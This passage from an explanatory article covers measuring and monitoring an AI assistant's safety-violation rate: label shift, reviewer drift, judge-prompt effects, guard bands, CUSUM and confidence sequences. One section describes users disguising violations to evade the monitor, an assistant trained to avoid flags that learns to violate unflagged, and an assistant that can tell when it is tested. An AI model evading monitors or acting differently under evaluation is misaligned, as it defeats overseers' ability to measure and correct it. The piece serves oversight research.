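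Lipton and colleagues point out that this is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same. They assume that the disease looks the same as before. More patients have pneumonia, but their X-rays resemble those of earlier patients with pneumonia, and healthy patients' X-rays resemble those of earlier healthy patients. The program uses only the X-ray, so it must flag the same share of each group as before, which means that H and F are unchanged.

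The estimator then works in three steps:

1. On old labelled cases, measure how often the program gives each answer for each true class.
2. On new unlabelled cases, count how often it gives each answer.
3. Find the mix of true classes that would produce those counts.

With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The general version handles any number of classes, so it would also suit a monitor that sorts violations by type. The general version further requires that the old cases include every class that occurs in the new ones, and that the program's answers differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. For a yes-or-no monitor, the second condition means H and F can't be equal.

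Label shift is a reasonable assumption for a disease such as pneumonia, which causes much the same symptoms in January as in August. It is also reasonable for a safety monitor if more people start making the same kinds of request, but it fails when a new kind of violation appears. If the assessor counts the disguised violations as a new class, the old data contains no examples of that class. If the assessor counts them as ordinary violations, then violations no longer look the way they did in the old data. Either way, the estimate is 0.2% when the true rate is 0.6%.

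A monitor's scores can even reverse from one kind of text to another. *Represented but misread* trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models to separate AI-written newspaper articles from human ones. On chat messages, the classifiers from two Gemma models had a median d' of −0.46, which means they tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages. An assessor who carried H and F over from one kind of text to the other would correct in the wrong direction.

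If the company stores the monitor's scores, the assessor can partly test the label-shift assumption by estimating the violation rate at several cut-offs. If only the base rate has changed, every cut-off should give the same estimate. The next table uses the launch values of H and F at each cut-off. In the third column, the monitor now scores every conversation 0.14 standard deviations higher, which has the same effect as the looser threshold in the first example.

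| F at launch | Estimate if violations rose to 0.76% | Estimate if all scores rose | Estimate with disguised violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.33% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.77% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.76% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The assessor can rule out a change in the base rate as the only cause without any new labels, because the estimates in the third column disagree by far more than errors in the launch test set could explain. But the estimates in the last column are wrong even though they agree perfectly, because the monitor flags disguised violations at the same rate as harmless conversations at every cut-off.

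### Human reviewers and rare violations

Fresh labels and double-labelling both rely on people, whose thresholds can move when violations become more or less common. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

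Later work has confirmed that this is mostly a change of threshold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much more evidence before saying one was present. The threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the differences between people, with no reliable change in d'. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

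Few of these experiments tested rates below 1%, but the hypothetical assistant's violation rate is 0.2%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one data set that did go that low, from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A particular kind of violation can easily be that rare, even when violations as a whole are not.

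Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. In a study closer to safety review, participants judged whether 240 research proposals were ethical. When unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

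Feedback appears to explain much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people with feedback became less willing to say "blue", and people without it became more willing. Their d' stayed about the same. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, while people without it notice only that they keep answering "not blue" and compensate by becoming more willing to say "blue".

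The effect without feedback is the less certain of the two. *How one block of trials influences the next* found only a weak effect in a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, and it wasn't statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments with road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback removed the stricter threshold but didn't reliably produce a looser one. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, also doubt that the effect is universal, since it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

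Safety reviewers seldom get feedback, because their own labels usually serve as the right answer. Their thresholds are therefore more likely to loosen or stay the same than to tighten as violations become rarer. If reviewers begin to mark even one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a violation, the monthly estimate will include nearly 1,000 violations that didn't happen. A company that has reduced its violations could then see little improvement in its figures.

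The share of violations in a reviewer's queue can change even when the overall violation rate doesn't. At launch, about 14% of flagged conversations are violations, compared with one in 2,470 unflagged conversations, so reviewers who read only flagged conversations may end up with a different threshold from those who read only unflagged ones. If the monitor's threshold loosens, the share of flagged conversations that are violations falls to about 10%, which could shift the reviewers' thresholds too. Mixing flagged and unflagged conversations in one queue, without showing which is which, at least gives every reviewer the same mix.

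### Keeping reviewers' thresholds steady

Many attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Having two people search together gave mixed results.

Adding extra targets whose answers are known has helped people find more of the rare ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes when only 10% of the images contained one. Adding 50 images with a T, and pointing it out after each answer, raised the hit rate on the other images without a noticeable increase in false alarms. An earlier version of this remedy did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.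 The benefit may also be narrow, because students who looked for two different letters improved most on the one that appeared more often among the extra images. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

A company can add known violations and known harmless conversations to its reviewers' queue, so that the assessor can measure how often reviewers miss violations and how often they flag harmless conversations. The violations should cover every kind in the rubric. A reviewer who starts marking more of the known harmless conversations as violations is drifting.

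Misses may sometimes have a cause other than the threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter shifts may help reviewers more than better instructions would. Nearly all of this research uses images, though, and reading a long conversation is a different task.

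### How language-model judges respond to a stated base rate

A language-model judge that reads each conversation separately can't detect that violations have become rarer. But its instructions may include a sentence on how common violations are, and someone may update that sentence.

*Represented but misread*, the November 2026 study of models judging whether German texts were AI-written, found that raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the threshold c by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14. The threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share.

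The change in sensitivity (d') was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough to test the theory properly, the criterion (c) changed in all 14, while d' changed reliably in only three.

Details that should be irrelevant also moved c. Swapping the order of the two possible answers moved it by 0.78 on average, and adding a sentence about the share of AI texts moved it by 0.42.

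Suppose a new sentence saying that violations are very rare caused such a shift in the hypothetical monitor, raising its c by 1.19. Its H would fall from 80% to 36% and its F from 1% to 0.02%. Monthly flags would drop from 11,580 to about 950, even though the number of violations stayed at 2,000.

Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so an ideal judge would multiply its own odds by 16 for every text. Before the training that turns them into assistants, all six models adjusted by less than this. After it, five of the six adjusted by more than the ideal judge would, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9 on a logarithmic scale. For one small Gemma model, the adjustment fell by almost half when the sentence stating the base rate gave the share of human texts first. An engineer therefore can't predict the new threshold from the number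 in the prompt, and has to remeasure H and F after any edit to the prompt.

The same training also lowered d' by 0.34 on average, so a new version of a judge may differ in discrimination as well as in threshold, even if the company doesn't change the prompt. These were open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and many of them could barely do the task, so the effects may not be the same size in a strong model judging safety violations.

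Retraining can also let the base rate of violations affect a monitor. Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare during training. On a test where that category was also rare, the network recognized only 61% of its members, compared with nearly all of the common category. Similarly, a company that retrains its classifier on recent traffic after several months with few violations could end up with a stricter threshold for flagging them, and the shortage of violations would make the change harder to notice.

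### When users and models adapt to the monitor

The drift described so far does not depend on the monitor's decisions. But people who want forbidden help will learn which requests get blocked and reword them, and some will tell others what worked. The violations that remain will be the ones the monitor is worst at catching.

H can fall even if no user learns to evade the monitor. Suppose again that the monitor catches 95% of blatant violations and 50% of disguised ones, and that two thirds are blatant, so H is 80%. The company closes the account of every user whose violation the monitor flags. Of the original 2,000 violators, about 67 who commit blatant violations and 333 who commit disguised ones remain. If they carry on as before, they will commit 400 violations the following month, and the monitor will catch about 230 of them, or 57.5%. An assessor who still used an H of 80% would divide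 the 230 hits by 0.8 and report 288 violations instead of 400.

The assistant can adapt too. If a company trains it to avoid flags, it may learn to stop committing violations or to commit them in ways the monitor doesn't flag. Either would lower the flag rate. Less obvious kinds of training can cause the same problem. For example, if the company removes every flagged conversation from the next version's training data, the unflagged violations stay in. If the assistant can tell when it is being tested, the company may also measure H on violations unlike those in real use.

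The false-alarm rate, F, can change for similar reasons. Nurses whose questions keep getting flagged may start to mention the hospital and the patient, and the monitor will then raise fewer false alarms on their questions.

In all of these cases, the label shift assumption fails because the monitor's past decisions helped shape current violations. Old values of H and F describe violations from before people and models adapted. Adding more old cases to the test set would make those values more precise, but no more relevant to current violations.

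The assessor needs some evidence from a source nobody has had a chance to adapt to. One such source is a second monitor whose flags the company never uses to block users or train the assistant. Violators get no direct feedback from it, although a disguise that fools the first monitor may also fool the second. Random review of unflagged conversations is harder to evade, because a user can't avoid selection by rewording a request, but it will still miss violations the reviewer can't recognize.

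## Deciding over time whether the standard holds

After reviewers count the violations in a sample, the assessor decides whether the standard holds. In this detection problem, reviewing more conversations improves discrimination, and the number of violations the assessor will tolerate is the threshold.

### Pass marks and audit size

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of one month's conversations and label every one correctly. If they read 598 and find no violations, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, because an assistant exactly at that limit would produce a sample with no violations only 5% of the time (0.995⁵⁹⁸). But an assistant at the launch rate of 0.2% would usually fail this audit too, because it has only a 30% chance of producing no violations in 598 conversations.

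A larger audit can allow a few violations. The next table gives the highest pass mark that keeps an assistant at the limit from passing more than 5% of the time:

| Conversations reviewed | Most violations allowed | Assistant at 0.5% passes | Assistant at 0.2% passes | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 5.0% | 30% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.0% | 41% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 3.7% | 85% | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 3.8% | 97% | 3.7 |

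The last column measures how well each audit distinguishes the two assistants. A failed audit counts as a hit if the assistant's violation rate is 0.5% and as a false alarm if it is 0.2%. Changing the number of violations an audit allows reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the audit of 3,000 conversations allowed up to 11 violations, the assistant at 0.2% would pass 98% of the time, but the assistant at the 0.5% limit would pass 18% of the time.

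An assistant that only narrowly complies will usually fail. At a true rate of 0.4%, it would pass the audit of 3,000 conversations about 15% of the time. To raise that to 85% while keeping the same 5% risk of passing an assistant exactly at the limit, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 conversations.

These figures also depend on how accurate the labels are. If reviewers overlook one violation in ten, an assistant at the limit will pass the audit of 3,000 about 8% of the time instead of 3.7%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task, warns that such guarantees hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

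### Burden of proof and guard bands

The pass marks above put the burden of proof on the company. A regulator who wants to impose a fine may have to prove the opposite, that the rate is over the limit. With a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an assistant at the limit, the regulator would need at least 23 violations in 3,000 conversations. A sample with 9 to 22 violations proves neither compliance nor a breach, so the assessor needs a third verdict, "undecided":

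| True rate | Holds (0–8 violations) | Undecided (9–22) | Breached (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 85% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4% | 15% | 84% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.7% | 93% | 3.2% |
| 1.0% | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

Laboratories that test products against legal limits have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes three standard rules for handling it. Under simple acceptance, a product passes if its measured value is within the limit. The producer and the user share the risk of a wrong decision, which can be as high as 50% when the measurement is very close to the limit. In the example, simple acceptance would allow 15 violations in 3,000 conversations, and an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.6% would pass 29% of the time.

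Guarded acceptance sets the pass mark inside the limit, and the gap between them is called a guard band. A common guard band is twice the measurement's standard uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, a product that passes with that guard band has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. The pass mark of 8 in 3,000 works similarly. It is a rate of 0.27%, which leaves a guard band of 0.23 percentage points.

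Guarded rejection puts the guard band on the other side of the limit, for cases where an authority wants clear evidence before punishing anyone. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should write a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

Guard bands are still in use. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gives examples of a rule that passes a product only if the probability of a false pass is below a chosen maximum.

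Guarded acceptance suits the decision to keep an AI system in service, since outsiders bear much of the harm from a false pass. Guarded rejection suits decisions about fines. The assessor can apply both rules to the same sample, and results that satisfy neither are undecided. But a guard band doesn't make up for violations that the reviewers can't recognize. The OIML guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of.

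### Why repeated checks mislead

Repeating the assessment every month makes a false alarm more likely over time. For an assistant exactly at the limit, twelve independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). For an assistant at 0.2%, a false alarm would remain very unlikely even after twelve checks.

Repeating an audit can also produce a false pass. A company whose assistant is at the limit has a 36% chance of passing the audit of 3,000 at least once in twelve attempts. The assessor should therefore count every audit, including any that the company calls practice runs.

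When the number of checks is known in advance, the assessor can use the Bonferroni correction. With twelve checks, each gets a false-alarm risk of about 0.42%. This raises the threshold for declaring a breach from 23 violations to 27 and lowers the chance of detecting a true violation rate of 1% in any one month from 92% to 73%.

Repeatedly checking a growing sample causes a similar problem, even though the checks are no longer independent. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated runs of up to 1,000 yes-or-no results. They used an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It had that error rate when they checked once, but when they recalculated it as the data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

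*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, simulates an assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, just under the limit of 30%. Each week for 50 weeks, a language model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Calculating a new confidence interval each week raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. A method designed for repeated checks raised none, although this was a single simulated run.

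### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long used control charts to check for changes. The basic type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives a false alarm rate of about one in 370 observations if the measurements follow a normal curve. The average wait for an alarm, called the average run length, should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

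If reviewers read 3,000 of the assistant's conversations each month and the violation rate is the same as at launch, they should find about six violations a month, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The chart would therefore raise an alarm at 14 or more. A run of months with 11 or 12 violations would not trigger one, although such a run is very unlikely at the launch rate.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, catches such runs by adding up the excess. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Each month, the assessor calculates

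S = max(0, last month's S + this month's violations − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level h. The reference value k is the number of violations that leaves the sum unchanged. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends putting k halfway between the normal average and the level the chart is meant to detect. For normally distributed data, this gives the fastest detection of that change for a given rate of false alarms.

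To detect a doubling from 6 violations to 12, the assessor could use k = 9 and h = 6. If the monthly counts are 7, 6, 11, 10 and 12, then S is 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the chart raises an alarm in the fifth month. The next table compares the average number of months until each chart raises an alarm:

| True violation rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (no change) | 280 | 390 |
| 0.3% | 14 | 9 |
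| 0.4% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms and still detects the smaller increases sooner. But an alarm means only that the rate has probably risen since launch. A rise to 0.3% would still be within the limit, so the assessor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) applied the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, to a system that reuses stored answers to similar questions. For one brand's queries, the share of borderline cases where the stored answer was correct was 1.01% in the tuning data but later shifted. The test detected the shift after 664 of 1,106 new labelled cases. Comparing the new data with the old in eight successive blocks detected it in the fifth block, which includes the 664th case. Both methods used only labels that such a system already collects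 for tuning.

### Confidence sequences

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee. It is a series of intervals, recalculated as labels arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The assessor can therefore check the intervals and stop at any time without increasing the risk of error.

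One way to construct such a guarantee is to imagine a series of bets. The assessor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the violation rate is above the limit. After each reviewed conversation, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (z − limit)

where z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake, which the assessor must choose before seeing the label. With a limit of 0.5% and a stake of 1, each violation almost doubles the money (× 1.995) and each harmless conversation reduces it by 0.5% (× 0.995).

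If the true rate is within the limit, these bets don't make money on average, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An assessor who declares a breach at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm. For a different risk δ, the target is 1/δ units. If the true rate is 1%, the assessor would need roughly 1,700 conversations on average to reach 20 units.

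To show that the standard holds, the assessor bets the other way and multiplies the running total by 1 + λ × (limit − z). With a stake of λ = 0.6, a harmless conversation raises the total by 0.3% and a violation lowers it by about 60%. An assistant with no violations would pass after about 1,000 conversations. That is about 400 more than the 598 in the one-off audit, because the assessor can check the result after every conversation. An assistant with a violation rate of 0.2% would need about 2,600 conversations on average.

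The confidence sequence contains every rate that bets like these haven't yet ruled out. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a sequence to choose among three verdicts. The system passes if the upper bound is at or below the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, sampling continues.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead compare a deployed model with its own performance at launch. They calculate an upper bound on the launch error rate from labelled test data and a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The rule also works with a fixed limit, and it holds however the data change, as long as the cases are independent.

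This approach reacts only to changes that do harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only one distortion consistently triggered the alarm, and it arguably looks the least harmful to a person. A detector for any change in the images might have raised alarms for distortions that the network could handle.

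Confidence sequences are well established in statistics but new to this kind of oversight. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026) reported that nobody had yet used these methods to assess governance evidence.

### Adding a judge's labels

Human labels are the main cost of a confidence sequence, so researchers have tried to supplement them with labels from a model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas with prediction-powered inference. At each step of the experiments, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. A judge model labelled all 16, and its error on the case with a true label helped correct the estimate from the others. The monitor could also use past cases to set the weight given to the judge's labels.

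In the language-model test, the deployed model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several benchmarks. The researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the model's average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm near step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. It needed about 30 fewer human labels, but the judge had to label about 7,500 extra cases.

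Alarms came earlier with better judges. With the weight learned from past cases, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. The total risk of a false alarm was set at 25%, which is high when an alarm could lead to a product being taken offline. Lowering that risk would delay every alarm.

The test measured wrong answers, which are far more common than safety violations. Zhang and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the delay. It shows that a good judge makes the estimate less variable, but giving the judge more weight widens the range of values the estimate can take, which weakens the confidence bound. For the invented monitor, with violations at 1% and a limit of 0.5%, the formula gives a delay only about 10% shorter than with human labels alone, even at the best weight.

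### Monitoring without human labels

Some methods use no new human labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) track classifiers that keep updating themselves after deployment. Their method uses the classifier's own uncertainty in place of its errors. In tests on several datasets, it detected harmful changes without raising false alarms. An earlier method by Amoukou and colleagues uses a separate model to estimate errors.

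The guarantee depends on an assumption about the stand-in for errors. In the terms of the invented monitor, false alarms as a share of all conversations must not exceed the launch share by more than the share of missed violations. If that is true, the violation rate is at least the current flag rate minus the share of false alarms at launch, which was 0.998%. Applied to three of the earlier examples of drift, ignoring sampling error, this gives:

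| What changed | True rate | Flag rate | Calculated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations became more common | 0.76% | 1.60% | 0.60% |
| Harmless conversations became more alarming | 0.2% | 1.60% | 0.60% |
| Users disguised their violations | 0.6% | 1.16% | 0.16% |

In the first row, the minimum is correct and shows the breach. In the second row, the assumption fails, and the assessor would declare a breach that hadn't happened. In the last row, the minimum is correct but useless, because the method can't count violations that the monitor rates as harmless. In an image test by Zhang and colleagues, the method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the period studied, while both methods that used human labels did.

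*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that if a situation with drift and one without it leave exactly the same record, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer in both, so it can't be right in both. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The assessor needs information from outside the record, such as human labels on a random sample.

### Running averages and current risk

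The methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, Zhang and colleagues, and Schirmer and colleagues all track the average error rate since monitoring began. A long good record can then hide a serious new problem. Suppose the assistant has a violation rate of 0.2% for twelve months, after which it jumps to 1%:

| Months since the jump | Average since launch | Average of the last three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.47% |
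| 2 | 0.31% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.49% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.52% | 1.0% |

After the jump, the average since launch doesn't exceed the 0.5% limit until the eighth month, and 80,000 violations occur in that time. If the jump had followed three good years instead of one, the average would take 22 months to exceed the limit. These figures use the true averages, so an assessor working from samples would usually need longer.

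The glide tutorial shows the same delay in a second simulation. The hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the 30% limit in week 18, but the alarm came in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. By week 50, the true rate was 63% and the average since the start was only 44%.

A short window of recent data allows a faster check but contains fewer cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detectors generally picked up changes in satellite images more often with larger windows, but larger windows take longer to fill.

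*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting method to test whether the current error rate is above the limit. The stake changes over time, because an assessor with a fixed stake would keep losing money during good months. After twelve months at an error rate of 0.2%, with 3,000 reviews a month and a stake of 1, recovering the losses and reaching 20 units would take almost two years at 1%. The method avoids most of these losses by betting nothing while the recent average is below the limit. CUSUM has a similar protection, because its sum can't fall below zero.

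In one experiment, a classifier had to reject images of an unfamiliar kind, which became more common every 200 steps. The error limit and the permitted risk of a false alarm were both 10%. A running average with no allowance for chance raised too many false alarms. The betting method's guarantee held, and the method followed the true error rate more closely than others with the same guarantee, though it reacted later than the running average. Timans and colleagues warn that shorter windows make the method react faster but increase the chance of false alarms. They also show that problems that start later can take longer to detect.

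An assessor can limit the influence of old data by starting a new test each month while the earlier ones continue. For this design, Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's result that if each test has a risk δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm across all the tests is at least 1/δ months. That minimum is 20 months when δ is 5% and 100 months when it is 1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another way to use confidence sequences to detect changes, which on average detects more harmful changes sooner.

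The choice of method should follow the wording of the standard. An average since January suits an annual limit. For a monthly limit, the assessor should base the verdict on that month's sample and use a CUSUM or a betting test for early warning.

### What each verdict should trigger

The company should decide in advance what it will do after each verdict, because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result. One reasonable plan is:

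| Verdict | Immediate action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Keep the assistant in service | Draw the next monthly sample |
| Undecided | Tighten safeguards and postpone expansion | Review more conversations by a fixed deadline |
| Breached | Restrict the affected context or return to the last version that passed | Find the cause, repair it and pass a new audit |

Without a deadline, a company could avoid a finding of breach indefinitely by reviewing too few conversations. If the standard still hasn't been shown to hold by the deadline, the company should restrict the assistant as it would after a breach, though a regulator might need stronger evidence for a fine. The assessor can't add conversations to an undecided sample and repeat the ordinary test, because that is another form of repeated checking. The assessor can add conversations by using a confidence sequence or a two-stage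 audit that divides the 5% risk between the stages in advance.

After a breach, the new audit should include only conversations from after the repair. The company also needs to know whether the assistant, its users or the monitor changed, since retraining the assistant won't fix a faulty monitor.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) tested whether linking verdicts to actions helps. Their system labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below the limit, the system keeps running and makes only adjustments that need few resources. When the bound is above the limit, it hands cases to a fallback such as human review, then returns to an earlier model or retrains.

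On a stream of medical images from different hospitals, with an error limit of 20%, the results were:

| Policy | Safety violations | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms but take no action | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt continuously | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Act on the upper bound | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The researchers chose the costs, which are 12 units for retraining, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 0.3 for a handover, so another company's ranking could differ. The first row is also an easy comparison, since an alarm that nobody acts on can't prevent anything. Acting on the bound also did better than scheduled retraining at a lower cost, which is stronger evidence.

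Lamaakal and colleagues treat an undecided result like a breach because they require proof that a system is safe before it can keep running. That would be expensive when violations are rare. With 3,000 reviews a month, an assistant with a 0.2% violation rate would be undecided about two months a year, and the company would have to hand the assistant's work to people each time. Milder measures for an undecided month are more practical, as long as the deadline is short.

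The most severe violations need a response before any of these tests can give a result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed records of AI agents using tools. Over four further episodes, agents with no monitoring committed two violations on average. One monitor compared a normal violation rate of 5% with a bad rate of 50%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With those settings, one violation isn't enough evidence to raise an alarm, so the monitor can't stop an agent before its second violation. The paper concludes that short deployments also need runtime checks and limits on what an agent can access. For violations too severe to allow twice, the company should block the dangerous actions in advance and investigate every case immediately, whatever the monthly rate.
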